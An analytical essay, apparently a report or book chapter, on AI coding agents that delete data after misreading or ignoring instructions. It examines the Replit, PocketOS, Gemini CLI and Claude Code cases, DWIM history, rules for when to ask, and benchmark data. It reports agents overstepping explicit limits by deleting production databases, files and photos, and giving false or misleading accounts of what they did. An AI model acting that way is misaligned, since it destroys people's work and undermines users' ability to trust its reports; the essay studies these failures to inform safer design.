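The rule in the Replit case was just as plain. Replit lets people build software by describing what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who founded SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, spent nine days using Replit's agent to build a front end for a database of business contacts. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he told the agent to freeze the code and returned to find that it had erased the data. SaaStr puts the loss at 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion in a post quoted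 by Fortune (2025) and called it unacceptable.

Lemkin had told the agent not to change code without permission, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025). SFist (2025) quotes the instruction as "always show all proposed changes before implementing". If the agent had obeyed, Lemkin could have objected before the change was made, as a chat user can. He could have rejected the command without understanding it, because he didn't want any changes during the freeze.

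Outside a freeze, Lemkin might have missed the danger. SaaStr admits it never suspected that the app used a single database for both testing and live data. Someone who believed the two were separate could have approved a command to clear what looked like test records. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, and nothing in Replit enforced it. Two days after reporting the deletion, Lemkin complained that the agent had broken a freeze again.

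Lemkin then nearly lost the data for good because he believed the agent when it said that a rollback, which returns a project to an earlier state, could not restore the database. The rollback did work, and as The Stack pointed out, Replit had already documented that rollbacks covered database changes. Lemkin told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

An agent also broke a stated limit in a smaller case from early 2026. Nick Davidov, an investor, asked Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, to organize his wife's desktop. Docker, which sells tools for isolating software, reports that he gave permission to delete only temporary Office files. The agent deleted a folder with 15 years of family photos, at least 15,000 files. According to Landymore, Davidov later recovered the photos. He could have stopped the deletion if the agent had shown him the folder's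 name.

### Did the PocketOS agent misread anything?

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. Cursor, an AI coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to April 24, 2026. The main first-hand account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane.

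Crane writes that the agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes, when it ran into a credential mismatch, meaning that some login detail was wrong. It searched for an API token, a code that lets software send commands to an online service, and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It used the token to tell PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, to delete a storage volume. The volume contained the production data. Deleting it also removed the backups that PocketOS could see, and the whole incident took nine seconds.

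The newest backup Crane could restore was three months old. His customers had people arriving to collect cars the next morning but no record of their reservations. He spent the day helping his customers rebuild the bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway recovered all the data, which took two days according to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*.

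Crane writes that the agent chose to delete the volume "entirely on its own initiative". Railway had good reason to blame a careless instruction from its customer, but Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab also writes, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, that nobody had told the agent to delete a database. Some reports instead describe the deletion as a misread instruction. Business Today's *It took 9 seconds* (2026) says the agent misinterpreted a command to "clean up unused resources", which would make the incident similar to the branch example, but that command does not appear in Crane's post.

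Business Today also seems to get other details wrong. It says PocketOS granted the agent access to Railway, but Crane says the agent found a token created for managing web domains. It says the agent bypassed a "soft delete", which keeps deleted data for a while so it can be restored, but Abdelwahab says the command the agent used had no such protection at the time. The article also reprints the agent's statement that nobody had asked it to delete anything, which contradicts the article's own account.

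The second source for a misreading is weaker still. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an incident database entry, says the agent acted after "misinterpreting a routine task", but the page labels this summary as AI-generated. We can set aside the clean-up command unless someone produces the original conversation. Crane prints the agent's later explanation in full but only summarizes the task, so we can't rule out that the task was vague in some other way.

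The claim that the agent broke explicit rules also needs qualifying. When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it quoted a rule against running destructive Git commands unless the user requested them. It also quoted an instruction never to guess, which appears to be one of PocketOS's own rules. The deletion plainly went against the purpose of both, but the Git rule didn't literally cover it, because deleting a cloud volume is not a Git command. Perhaps a rule that named cloud storage would have worked better, though the Replit agent broke a rule that did cover its actions.

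### What is a confession worth?

In the same explanation, the agent wrote it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging. If this is true, the agent had a false belief about the system. This account is plausible, but the only evidence for it is text the model generated after the event.

A language model asked to explain what it did writes an answer that fits the conversation so far. The conversation may include its rules and the commands it ran, so the model can often describe these accurately, and anyone with the log can check. It has no comparable record of why it chose one command over another. Being asked also encourages the model to admit fault, and chat models, as we have seen, readily apologise when a user suggests they are wrong. The Verge told readers of *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* to treat the details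 with caution for a similar reason.

The Replit agent wrote that it had "panicked" after some database queries returned nothing, and SaaStr's account repeats this as the cause. But the agent also told Lemkin, wrongly, that it had destroyed every version of the database. Since it was wrong about whether a backup existed, we shouldn't rely on its explanation of why it acted as it did.

The command is better evidence. It contained the word "volumeDelete" and an identification number, but nothing to show that the volume held production data. Crane could have stopped it, because he expected a fix for a credential problem and had no reason to want storage deleted. A less attentive reader might have assumed the agent was working only in staging and allowed the command. Crane writes that Railway required no confirmation, but he doesn't say whether Cursor was set to require approval before running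 commands.

Anthropic's log contains a very similar first step. An agent hit an authentication error partway through a task and, instead of asking, searched the computer's settings for other tokens. This makes Crane's account of how the agent got its token more believable and suggests that the behavior didn't depend on an unusual request.

### When the agent was wrong about the system

In September 2026, a developer reported on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 of his working files. He had asked for eleven repairs to software that analyzed historical options prices. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* reports that he told the agent to work on copies and leave the originals alone. Ten of the repairs went well. In the eleventh, the agent needed to replace an old test copy of the project, so it wrote a script to delete that copy.

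The old copy contained 614 junctions, Windows folders that point to another location on the computer, and these pointed to the live files. Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači* says the script was supposed to avoid following symbolic links, a similar kind of pointer, but didn't recognize junctions. It followed them and deleted the files they pointed to, including the data Git needed to restore the project. In 103 seconds it removed 55,550 files, only 7,332 of which belonged to the test copy.

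The agent broke an explicit instruction to leave the originals alone. But the precaution against symbolic links in its script suggests it was trying to follow the instruction and misunderstood how Windows worked. The precaution is better evidence of a false belief than a confession, because the agent wrote the script before anything went wrong.

Few people would have caught this by reading the script. They would have had to know the difference between a junction and a symbolic link and notice that the code handled only one of them. A list of the files the script was about to delete would have been much easier to check. It would have included more than seven times as many files as the test copy contained, many of them in the live folder.

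The figures are consistent with each other, but they all come from one Reddit post, which its author has since deleted. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* seems right to say that the agent "allegedly" deleted the files.

In July 2025 the product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent. As Vanlightly recounts in *Remediation*, Gupta told it to rename the folder it was working in and move the files into a new subfolder. The command to create the subfolder failed, but the agent carried on as though it had worked. When the destination folder doesn't exist, a move command may treat the folder's name as a new name for the file, in which case each file replaces the one before it. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* reports that all but one of the files were overwritten and that attempts to undo the damage failed.

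Gupta, posting as anuraag2601, published his own account, *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*. In a comment there, a reader quoted the agent's explanation that it had sent the files to "an unknown location". If the incident database is right, the agent had actually overwritten them. The agent was probably right that the first command had failed, but its explanation of what happened to the files was misleading.

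Someone reading each command before it ran would have seen nothing wrong, because creating a folder and then moving files into it is a sensible way to do the job. They would have caught the mistake only by checking that the folder existed before approving the first move.

In early 2026, an AI agent wiped the production systems of DataTalks.Club, a course platform run by Alexey Grigorev, including its database. Grigorev explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that he was moving another of his websites to Amazon's cloud. The agent deleted the systems by running a command in Terraform, a tool that creates and removes cloud systems based on written instructions. Fortune (2026) traces the deletion to a setup mistake on a new laptop, which left the automation unable to tell the live system from duplicates that were safe to delete. Grigorev later recovered the database.

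Terraform can show a plan of what it will create, change or destroy, then wait for a person to approve the plan before applying it. A commenter in the discussion *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) quotes Grigorev as saying that he let Claude Code run both the plan and apply steps instead of reading the plan himself. The quotation may not refer to the command that did the damage. But if he had read a plan to destroy his course database, he would almost certainly have stopped it, even without knowing what was wrong with the laptop.

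Willison (2025) shared an even simpler example that December. According to the post *Claude CLI deleted my entire home directory! Wiped my whole mac*, a user had asked Claude Code to clean up packages in an old project. The agent ran a command to delete three project folders and `~/`, shorthand for the user's entire home folder. Nobody knows why it included `~/`, but any developer who read the whole command could have caught the mistake.

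### Were permissions and backups the real cause?

A security engineer might say that an agent's reason for sending a command hardly matters, so this analysis of what agents understood is unnecessary. People and software both sometimes send the wrong command, so a well-designed system limits what one command can do and lets users undo it. On this view, PocketOS lost its database because a token for managing web domains could also delete production storage, and because Railway's interface carried out the deletion immediately.

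On April 13, eleven days before the PocketOS deletion, another Railway customer deleted the wrong production volume using the same command. In *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), the customer describes trying to fix a conflict between two volumes and doesn't mention an agent. A Railway employee replied, in *Postgress volume lost* (2026), that the deletion was immediate and permanent. Railway's 48-hour recovery period applied only to deletions made through its website.

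The same kind of accident happened years before coding agents. In January 2017, an engineer at the software company GitLab deleted a live database after mistaking it for a secondary copy. Voss writes that the windows for the two databases looked identical except for the server name. The engineer stopped the command within about two seconds, but 300 gigabytes were already gone. The company then discovered that none of its five backup systems had been working.

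Agents had too much access in most of the cases above. Replit's agent could change live data while working on a test version. Tom's Hardware reports that Grigorev had put both of his websites on the same infrastructure to save money and effort, even though Claude had advised against it. The developer who lost 48,218 files had no remote backup. SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* concludes that a system's architecture enforces limits that users can only request in a prompt.

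Whether people got their data back also depended mostly on whether a copy was out of the agent's reach. Lemkin, Crane, Grigorev and Davidov recovered their data, while Gupta and the Reddit user apparently didn't. Nothing suggests that the agents in the first four cases had understood their instructions any better.

The access-control explanation is strongest when the agent didn't need the permission it used to do the damage. PocketOS's agent didn't need to delete production storage to fix a problem in staging, so a narrower token would have prevented the loss regardless of what the agent believed. Separate databases would have protected SaaStr in the same way. A reader might have caught either mistake, but making the deletion impossible is safer than relying on someone to notice it.

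Permissions are less useful when the harmful action looks the same as the requested one. An agent asked to clean up branches needs permission to delete them, and that permission also covers Priya's branches. Gupta's agent needed to be able to move files because that was its job. In these cases, someone still has to check that the agent is acting on the right object or that the last step worked.

Being able to undo a deletion helps in both kinds of case if somebody notices in time. A 48-hour recovery period would have saved PocketOS a great deal of trouble, but it wouldn't save Priya's branch if she was the only person who would notice the loss and she was away for another month.

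The human accidents also differ from PocketOS because the GitLab engineer and the other Railway customer both meant to delete something and chose the wrong target, while nobody had asked the PocketOS agent to delete anything. Poor access control explains why the command did so much damage, but not why the agent sent it.

Most of these incidents don't have to be attributed to a single cause. PocketOS would have kept its database if the agent had stopped to ask, if Crane had seen and rejected the command, or if the token had carried narrower permissions. The choice matters when a company has to decide what to fix first, because one fix can reduce the value of another. Better recovery, for example, makes it less worthwhile to have someone read every command. For PocketOS, restricting the token would have been a better first step than asking Crane to approve more prompts.

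### How far can we trust the reports?

The people who write about these incidents usually have something at stake. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed his suppliers. Railway was defending its product, and Anthropic published its internal cases while promoting the automated check that blocked some of them. Crane and Railway agree on what the command was and that nobody requested a deletion, so those points are fairly reliable.

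They disagree about Railway's tokens and backups. Crane writes that the tokens can't be limited to particular tasks or environments, while Abdelwahab describes several narrower types and says that PocketOS's token had the broadest access. Crane thought the deletion had destroyed the recent backups. Abdelwahab says it only made them look unavailable, and that Railway also kept separate copies for disasters. Each may have been honestly describing the system as it appeared to them.

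Even small details change as people retell a story. Lemkin said he had told Replit's agent something eleven times in capital letters. According to SaaStr's account, this was about the code freeze, but in The Register's report the remark follows a description of the agent inventing 4,000 people. Other reports are wrong about which program was at fault. One developer accused Claude Code of discarding his unsaved work, but later traced the problem to a tool he had built himself.

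We also can't tell from the reports how common any kind of failure is. Herb Sutter, a well-known programmer, says in his post *Poll* that he regularly hears from companies about agents that unexpectedly deleted production data. Most of those stories probably never become public. The ones that do tend to involve a dramatic loss and an apology from the agent that people want to share. An agent that deletes the wrong branch after a vague request is less likely to make the news, and the user may blame themselves.

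We shouldn't use PocketOS or Replit as examples of ambiguous requests, but the small number of such requests in this collection doesn't show that ambiguity is a minor problem. The table gives the most likely classification of each case, and some classifications depend on unpublished details.

| Case | Kind of failure | Outcome | Could someone reading the step have caught it? | Could tighter access have prevented it? |
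|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote branches | Ambiguous wording | Deleted; recovery not reported | Probably, if it named the branches | Not without blocking the task |
| "Cancel my job" | Ambiguous wording | Deletion attempted | Yes, from the job's name | Only if the job was someone else's |
| Report sent to a public site | Context never stated | Blocked | Yes | Yes |
| Read-only billing access | Explicit limit broken | Blocked | Yes, if they knew the roles | Yes, with a cap on roles it could grant |
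| Replit and SaaStr | Explicit rule broken | Recovered | Yes, during the freeze | Yes |
| Family photos | Explicit limit broken | Recovered | Yes, if it named the folder | Yes |
| PocketOS | Unrequested deletion against the spirit of the rules; possible false belief | Recovered | Probably | Yes |
| 48,218 files | False belief | Apparently lost | Unlikely from the script; yes from a file list | Yes |
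| Gemini CLI | False belief | Apparently lost | Only by checking the previous step | Not without blocking the task |
| Course platform | False belief | Recovered | Yes, from a Terraform plan | Yes |
| Home folder | Unclear | Deleted; recovery not reported | Yes | Yes |

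## Can the agent do the interpreting itself?

If nobody reads an agent's interpretation before the agent acts, it has to catch its own misreadings. It can infer what the user meant from context, ask a question, or state its interpretation and wait for a correction. Programmers tried versions of all three more than fifty years ago in a feature called "Do What I Mean", or DWIM.

Warren Teitelman built DWIM for the programming system later named Interlisp. His *History of Interlisp* (2008) traces the idea to a night at a teletype whose sticking keys doubled his letters, producing names the system didn't recognize. Any competent programmer looking over his shoulder would have known what he meant to type, even without knowing what the program was for, and he saw no reason why the computer couldn't do the same. When the system encountered an unknown name, DWIM searched a list of likely words for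 the nearest match. If the match was very close, DWIM corrected the name without asking. If it was more doubtful, DWIM asked the user. When the user was away from the terminal, DWIM eventually answered yes or no for them, depending on how close the match was.

*Automatic Error Correction*, the DWIM chapter of an early Interlisp manual, describes two modes. In trusting mode, DWIM made most corrections on its own. In cautious mode, the default, it displayed each proposed correction to a user's program and waited for approval, but usually went ahead if the user didn't respond in time. In either mode, it corrected most errors in commands typed for immediate execution and ran the commands without waiting for approval.

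The manual says a wrong correction does no harm, because the user would have had to step in anyway once the program hit an error, and an undo command could reverse what DWIM had done. A footnote gives one exception, in which a mistaken correction starts a destructive computation and information is lost before the user can interrupt, but adds, "We have not yet had such an incident occur."

The best-known story about DWIM describes exactly that, and comes from the *DWIM* entry in the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang. Teitelman had added DWIM to the command interpreter at Xerox PARC, the research centre he joined in 1972. A programmer there typed `delete *$` to remove old backup files, which had names ending in a dollar sign. There were none, so DWIM reported that it was interpreting the command as `delete *`, which means "delete everything", and began running it. He stopped it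 after losing about half a dozen files.

### Did it happen?

The evidence for this story is weak. The Jargon File entry gives no date or source and doesn't name the victim. The June 1990 edition has an entry for DWIM without the story, so someone added the story later. Teitelman leaves it out of his history, although he concedes that some users reviled DWIM. Corderoy (2020), in *V9 shell [was Re*, repeats the story on a mailing list about Unix history, but he took it from the Jargon File, so his post isn't independent evidence.

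The *DWIM* chapter of the later Interlisp-D Reference Manual still says that no destructive incident had occurred. That doesn't settle the matter either, because the sentence is nearly identical to the one in the older manual and the editors may just have kept it. Also, the story is about PARC's command interpreter, which the manual doesn't cover.

The correction is odd but possible. Under the manual's matching rule, short words that differ by one character match poorly, and `*$` differs from `*` in one character out of two. But the manual also describes a special character, printed as a dollar sign, that stands for any number of characters, including none. If PARC's interpreter used the same convention, `*$` would have matched `*`. This is a guess about software nobody can now easily inspect, so the story is best treated as plausible folklore.

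In the story, DWIM displayed its interpretation of the command, and the user saw immediately that it was wrong. He still lost files because DWIM didn't wait for his answer. Corderoy's post quotes the Unix pioneer Doug McIlroy calling silent correction "a terrible idea", but announcing a correction is not much better if the user can't stop it.

DWIM did have some safeguards. If two words matched equally well, it did not choose between them. It asked the user before running an expression a second time, unless it could determine that the expression was safe to repeat. For ordinary spelling corrections, though, it decided by how likely the guess was to be right, regardless of what the corrected command would do. This worked when undo could reverse a mistake, as it nearly always could, but undo could not reverse the delete command.

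### When is a question worth asking?

A sensible rule for when to ask has to include the damage from a misreading as well as its probability. As before, m is the chance of a misreading and L is the loss from acting on it. Let q be the loss from asking a question. Guessing has an expected loss of mL, so the agent should ask when mL is greater than q, or equivalently when m is greater than q/L. If a question takes the user 2 minutes and recovering from the mistake would take 300, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a misreading is above 2/300, or 0.67%. If recovery takes only 10 minutes, the threshold rises to 20%.

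The idea goes back at least to Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). In a mixed-initiative interface, either the person or the software can take the next step. Horvitz's example was LookOut, a program that helped people schedule meetings and had to decide when they wanted its help. Lecture slides by Mutlu quote Horvitz's principle that "ideal action under uncertainty hinges on a consideration of expected utility". Expected utility is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

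Slides from UBC, the University of British Columbia, write this out for a program that is unsure whether the user has a particular goal. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then:

- expected utility of acting = p × (value of acting if the user wants it) + (1 − p) × (value of acting if the user doesn't)

The program works out the same sum for doing nothing and picks the option with the larger total. In the branch example, suppose, with invented numbers, that deleting the right branches saves the programmer 5 minutes, deleting the wrong ones loses 300, and doing nothing is worth zero. If p is the probability that the agent has the right branches, acting is worth 5p − 300(1 − p), which is positive only if the agent is more than 98.4% sure.

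The agent's third option is to ask the user. Microsoft's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* page lists deciding when to open a dialogue among LookOut's abilities. If a question takes two minutes and always gets a correct answer, asking is worth 5p − 2. That beats doing nothing when p is above 40% and beats acting when p is below 99.33%, so the agent should leave the branches alone if it thinks the user probably doesn't want them deleted, ask across the wide range in between, and act only when it is nearly certain. The upper limit is equivalent to the 0.67% rule, since 99.33% is 100% minus 0.67%.

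At the rule's threshold of 0.67%, the agent asks 150 questions for every misreading it prevents. Those questions take 300 minutes, as much time as they save, and 149 of them will look pointless to the person answering. Users who have seen that many pointless questions tend to stop reading them, as the professional testers in Anthropic's experiment did with permission prompts. If the answers catch only half the misreadings, the threshold doubles to 1.33%.

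The time lost to a question also depends on where the user is. If the user is at the keyboard, two minutes is a reasonable estimate. If the agent has to stop for an hour until the user returns from a meeting, and the user needs the result that day, the full hour may count as lost. With L still at 300 minutes, the threshold is then 20%. An agent loses less time if it can continue with other parts of the job while it waits.

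The hardest part is estimating m. An agent that puts the chance of a misreading at 0.1% when it is really 10% will follow the rule correctly and never ask. In the branch example, nothing about the word "old" suggests an unusual risk. The agent would have to suspect that this programmer, in this repository, might not mean the obvious thing.

### How often do agents ask?

Some agents ask many questions, while others ask almost none. In UnderSpecBench, the benchmark of underspecified requests, Ji and colleagues used a language model to classify the agent's final message in each run where it took no action. The categories were questions, refusals and deferrals, in which the agent only analysed the task or presented a plan or a dry run. A human checker agreed with the model on 85 of 100 messages.

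| Agent | Ended in a question | Refused or deferred | Safe success | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in Claude Code | 44.5% | 7.0% | 21.4% | 27.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 in OpenCode | 38.3% | 12.6% | 19.8% | 27.9% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in Codex | 31.8% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% |
| Codex-5.1-mini in OpenCode | 10.5% | 28.2% | 25.3% | 32.2% |
| DeepSeek-v4 in OpenCode | 1.7% | 4.2% | 36.8% | 46.3% |

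The rows don't add up to 100%, presumably because some runs ended without a usable message.

Much of the difference came from the model. Haiku asked often in both harnesses, while DeepSeek-v4 almost always went ahead without asking. The harness also mattered. Codex-5.1-mini asked about three times as often in OpenAI's Codex harness as in OpenCode, where it was more likely to stop with a plan or a dry run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by giving the model an explicit tool for questioning the user, and they advise people to choose a harness that has one.

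Their own figures give a reason for caution about that advice. Codex-5.1-mini asked questions in a larger share of its runs in Codex than in OpenCode, by 21 percentage points, yet it overstepped just as often, and its rate of safe success was about 10 points lower. The extra questions seem to have replaced correct actions and silent stops rather than harmful guesses. The comparison isn't decisive, because the two harnesses differ in other ways and no user was there to answer the questions, many of which might otherwise have led to safe successes. Still, asking more questions does little for safety if the agent asks about the wrong requests.

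Agents did ask more often when the target was vague, as they should. Clarity about the action had a less regular effect. For Haiku in Claude Code, the share of runs ending in a question rose from 30.2% at the clearest level to 33.9% and then 63.1%, but fell to 49.6% at the vaguest. Ji and colleagues explain that when the target is unclear, the agent can see the candidates and ask which branch the user means, but it may not know what to ask when the whole purpose is vague.

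The stakes made little difference to how often the agent asked. Haiku in Claude Code asked in 42.0% of runs when the operation was contained and 47.1% when it affected a shared or production system. Ji and colleagues call this flat, and reason that danger alone leaves no missing fact to ask about. But under the rule, a tenfold increase in L cuts the threshold to a tenth, so a much smaller doubt should prompt a question. The agent also doesn't need a missing fact to ask. It can say that the branch it is about to delete is on the shared server and ask whether to continue. DWIM's spelling corrections also didn't take the stakes into account.

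### What does an answer add?

UnderSpecBench counts the questions agents ask, but nobody answers them, so it cannot show how much answers would have helped. Ambig-SWE, the 2025 benchmark that found models poor at recognizing incomplete software requests, includes a simulated user who can answer. Its researchers removed details from real reports of software problems and had a language model that could see the full report play the user. Agents that could question this user did up to 74% better than agents given the same vague reports with nobody to ask.

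The 74% is a relative gain in the best case, so it doesn't mean that agents solved an additional 74% of all the tasks. The simulated user also had the missing details in front of it and replied at once, no matter how many questions the agent asked. A real user may be in a meeting, or may not know why the test fails. The benchmark also measures whether the agent fixed the problem, not whether it avoided deleting something.

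An agent can save time by asking only about the requests it is likely to misread. Suppose it gets 100 requests and would misread 5 of them, wasting 60 minutes each time. If each question takes 2 minutes, asking about every request takes 200 minutes and prevents a loss of 300. If the agent could pick out 20 requests that included 4 of the 5 misreadings, it would spend 40 minutes on questions and lose 60 to the misreading it missed. The total would be 100 minutes, half as long as asking every time. An agent that picked its 20 requests at random would catch only one misreading on average and lose 280 minutes in total, which is worse than asking every time.

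### Stating the interpretation first

Clarifying questions help only if the agent notices that it is unsure. An agent that is confident "old" means untouched for ninety days has no reason to ask. If the agent instead states its interpretation and waits, as in plan review, the programmer can catch a mistake the agent never suspected.

One statement can also cover several choices. If an agent has to settle ten details, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, it should ask about all ten under the 0.67% rule, which would take 20 minutes. A short list of the ten choices might take two minutes to read. The user can correct any that are wrong and ignore the rest, much as a chat user does with a draft.

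The disadvantage is that a statement needs a careful reader because, unlike a question, it doesn't point to the doubtful part. Suppose a statement takes half a minute to read and the reader notices 60% of the misreadings in it, roughly the share of overreaching actions that participants blocked in Yan's study. With 300 minutes at stake, stating the interpretation is worthwhile whenever the chance of a misreading exceeds about 0.28%. If readers notice only 13.6%, the rate at which Anthropic's testers stopped dangerous commands, the threshold rises to about 1.2%. Neither study tested statements like these, so the figures only illustrate how much depends on the reader's attention. Claude Code users rejected 39% of plans, which suggests that people do respond to a proposal they can argue with.

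The agent also needs a default for when the user doesn't reply. DWIM's cautious mode usually treated silence as approval, and Teitelman writes that users would go for coffee and come back to a finished computation with several corrections in it. That default suits fixing a misspelled function name. But an agent about to delete branches on a shared server should treat silence as a no, because the absent user is the one who would have mentioned Priya. Waiting for an explicit yes before every edit would remove much of the reason for using an agent, so the default has to depend on how hard the action is to undo.

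The agent also has to state its interpretation in terms the user can check. The programmer at PARC could easily understand DWIM's announcement because he knew what `delete *` would do. Someone new to the system might have read the same line and expected it to delete only the backup files.

### What developers tell their models to do

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish descriptions of how they want their models to behave, and both include a version of the trade-off above. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to weigh the harm of a wrong assumption against the burden of asking. For longer autonomous work, it wants the model and the user to agree on a scope of autonomy, which covers the side effects the user will accept and when the model should stop and check. The model is supposed to stay within that scope even if going outside it would help finish the task.

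Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, warns against reading a request too literally and against assuming too much about what the user "really" wants. It says Claude should ask when a request is truly ambiguous. Because stopping can waste a lot of time in long autonomous tasks, it suggests making choices visible and reversible so that work can continue. It also says a pause for confirmation is most likely to be worth the delay just before a destructive action. This amounts to asking more readily when L is large, which Haiku barely did in UnderSpecBench.

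These documents describe the companies' aims, not how their models behave. Even if GPT-6 Astra takes fewer destructive actions, as OpenAI claims, it could still go beyond an agreed scope, for example by editing files that nobody mentioned.

A model may go outside its authorized scope because it misunderstands the limit, or because it understands the limit but ignores it to make the task easier. Better inference would help only in the first case. This distinction resembles the one between misread intent and broken constraints in the session logs. A test that records only whether the model left its scope can't tell the two cases apart.

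A company can also have a second model compare each action with the user's request before the action is taken, but the second model won't have any information the user left out of the request either.

### Will stronger models make this unnecessary?

Inference may well replace much of the asking. DWIM could fix a doubled letter because it had a list of words and a measure of similarity. An agent today can read the whole repository, the project's instructions and the earlier conversation. From these it can learn that this team always archives branches before deleting them, or that "the old one" means the branch the user complained about ten minutes ago. Each such inference lowers m without taking the user's time, and people would rather work with a colleague who picks up such things than one who asks about them.

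The evidence that stronger models already do this reliably is mixed. OpenAI's description of Astra fits this hope, but the AM-Bench results suggest that a model can be good at carrying out a task without being good at handling an incomplete request.

Even if a better model misreads far fewer requests, many questions may still be worth asking. If the agent misreads one request in ten and a better model cuts that to one in a hundred, the expected time lost to a mistake that takes 300 minutes to repair falls from 30 minutes to 3. That is still longer than a two-minute question. With the better model, asking is no longer worthwhile when the mistake would take less than 200 minutes to repair, which probably includes most ordinary edits.

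The remaining limit is missing information, which even a more capable model would lack. Suppose two repositories are identical and come with the same message from the programmer. In one case, Priya has told the programmer over lunch that she is coming back to the billing branch, and in the other she has said she's abandoned it. The agent receives the same information in both cases, so it has no basis for treating them differently. Deleting the branch would destroy her work in the first case, while keeping it would leave some clutter in the second.

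Companies can ease this limit by giving agents more to read. Priya's return date may be in the team calendar, and her plans may be in a message the agent could search. But people don't write everything down, and an agent that can read everyone's messages creates other risks. Sometimes the person also hasn't formed an intention for the agent to find. The programmer had none about the release branches until seeing them on the list and realizing they should stay, so the agent couldn't have learned it from the files or by asking earlier.

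A capable agent can still recognize that it lacks the fact and choose an action that is acceptable either way. Suppose that twenty-nine of the forty branches untouched for ninety days are already merged and the other eleven contain unmerged work. Deleting the twenty-nine fits both readings of "old" and loses no work. The agent could do that straight away, leave the other eleven alone, and list them with the names of the people who last worked on them, so the programmer would see Priya's name while her branch still existed.

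## Could experience with chat have predicted these failures?

People had been correcting chat models for about two and a half years when Replit's agent erased SaaStr's data in July 2025. AI companies say they learn from this kind of everyday use, so they might have been able to predict from it what agents would get wrong.

### The case for learning from use

OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment. It releases a system, watches how people use it, fixes what goes wrong and applies the lessons to the next system. About two years after giving outside developers access to its models in June 2020, OpenAI wrote that it had learned far more about safety and misuse from deployment than it could have from research alone. The misuse it found often differed from what it had feared most.

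OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, a post that Fortune (2025) covered in March, explains why the company expects this to keep working. OpenAI once expected AI to leap from solving toy problems to changing the world. On that view, developers could prepare only by treating weak systems with exaggerated caution. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems, so it can "learn from the current system" how to make the next one safe. It adds that lessons from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for later ones. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, praised most of the post but accused the company of rewriting its history.

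Real use exposes failures that testing misses. An essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which went badly wrong in long conversations. Testing hadn't caught the problem, though it looked obvious in hindsight.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Google DeepMind, 2025) states the assumption behind this approach more carefully. It assumes "approximate continuity", meaning that general AI capabilities grow fairly smoothly and predictably with computing power, research effort and data. Progress could still be very fast in calendar time if AI speeds up the research.

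According to the paper, some surprises are acceptable under three conditions. A model shouldn't go from being unable to do a task to doing it reliably in a single jump. Jumps should be rare enough for developers to handle at reasonable expense. And each jump should affect only one narrow skill, so that the model's other weaknesses still limit what it can do in practice. Under these conditions, developers can extrapolate from current models and build safeguards in advance. Users also help, because they will probably discover abilities that the developers missed.

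In an interview published in June 2026, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind told 80,000 Hours that the method is to look at what is going wrong now, forecast perhaps a year ahead, and fix the problems with fairly normal research. Shah made an exception for a model's tendency to behave badly, which he thinks could change a lot from one model to the next, so companies need to test for it before each release.

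### What do tools change?

Approximate continuity is an assumption about models' general capabilities, and it can hold even when a company connects the same model to a shared repository. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses the term "affordances" for the resources and opportunities an AI system has for affecting the world. Capabilities set an upper limit on what a system can do, and affordances partly determine how close it gets to that limit. For example, a chat model that can write a correct command to delete a branch already has the capability, but it gains the affordance only when it gets permission to run the command.

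*We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) gives a hypothetical example from outside software, in which a lawyer asks an AI assistant to circulate a legal brief for feedback. The assistant doesn't realize that only the in-house team should see it, sends it more widely, and causes a privacy breach. A chat model with the same misunderstanding might suggest a list of recipients, and the lawyer would cross out anyone outside the team.

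DeepMind's three limits are easy to break if we apply them to access instead of capability. One software update can take a system from completely unable to delete a branch to reliably able. Such updates can be frequent, and command-line access lets a model do a very wide range of things. DeepMind's researchers can tolerate moderately large jumps partly because the dangers they worry about require a model to carry out complex plans reliably, whereas deleting forty branches takes one command.

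A model that acts without a reader could do much more damage than its record in chat suggests. Suppose users send a chat model 1,000 requests, the model misreads 100, and readers catch 80 of those. The other 20 do damage. If the same model acts without a reader and misreads requests just as often, all 100 do damage, five times as many. In general, if readers catch a share d of the misreadings, removing the readers multiplies the damage by 1/(1 − d). If readers catch 95%, the factor is 20. When people get better at correcting a chat model, it looks safer, but its safety record becomes a worse guide to what the same model would do alone.

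A developer can't use chat logs to estimate how much the damage would grow without users checking the output, because the logs don't show d, the share of misreadings that users caught. The correction rates in chat are consistent with users catching nine misreadings in ten, in which case removing them would multiply the damage by ten, or only three in ten, in which case it would multiply the damage by about 1.4.

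The calculation somewhat overstates the risk from agents, which can look things up and usually come with some kind of check, but the objection doesn't depend on the exact factor. A company could understand its model's abilities very well and still misjudge the risk of giving it tools, because users provided part of the safety it observed in chat.

### Who saw it coming?

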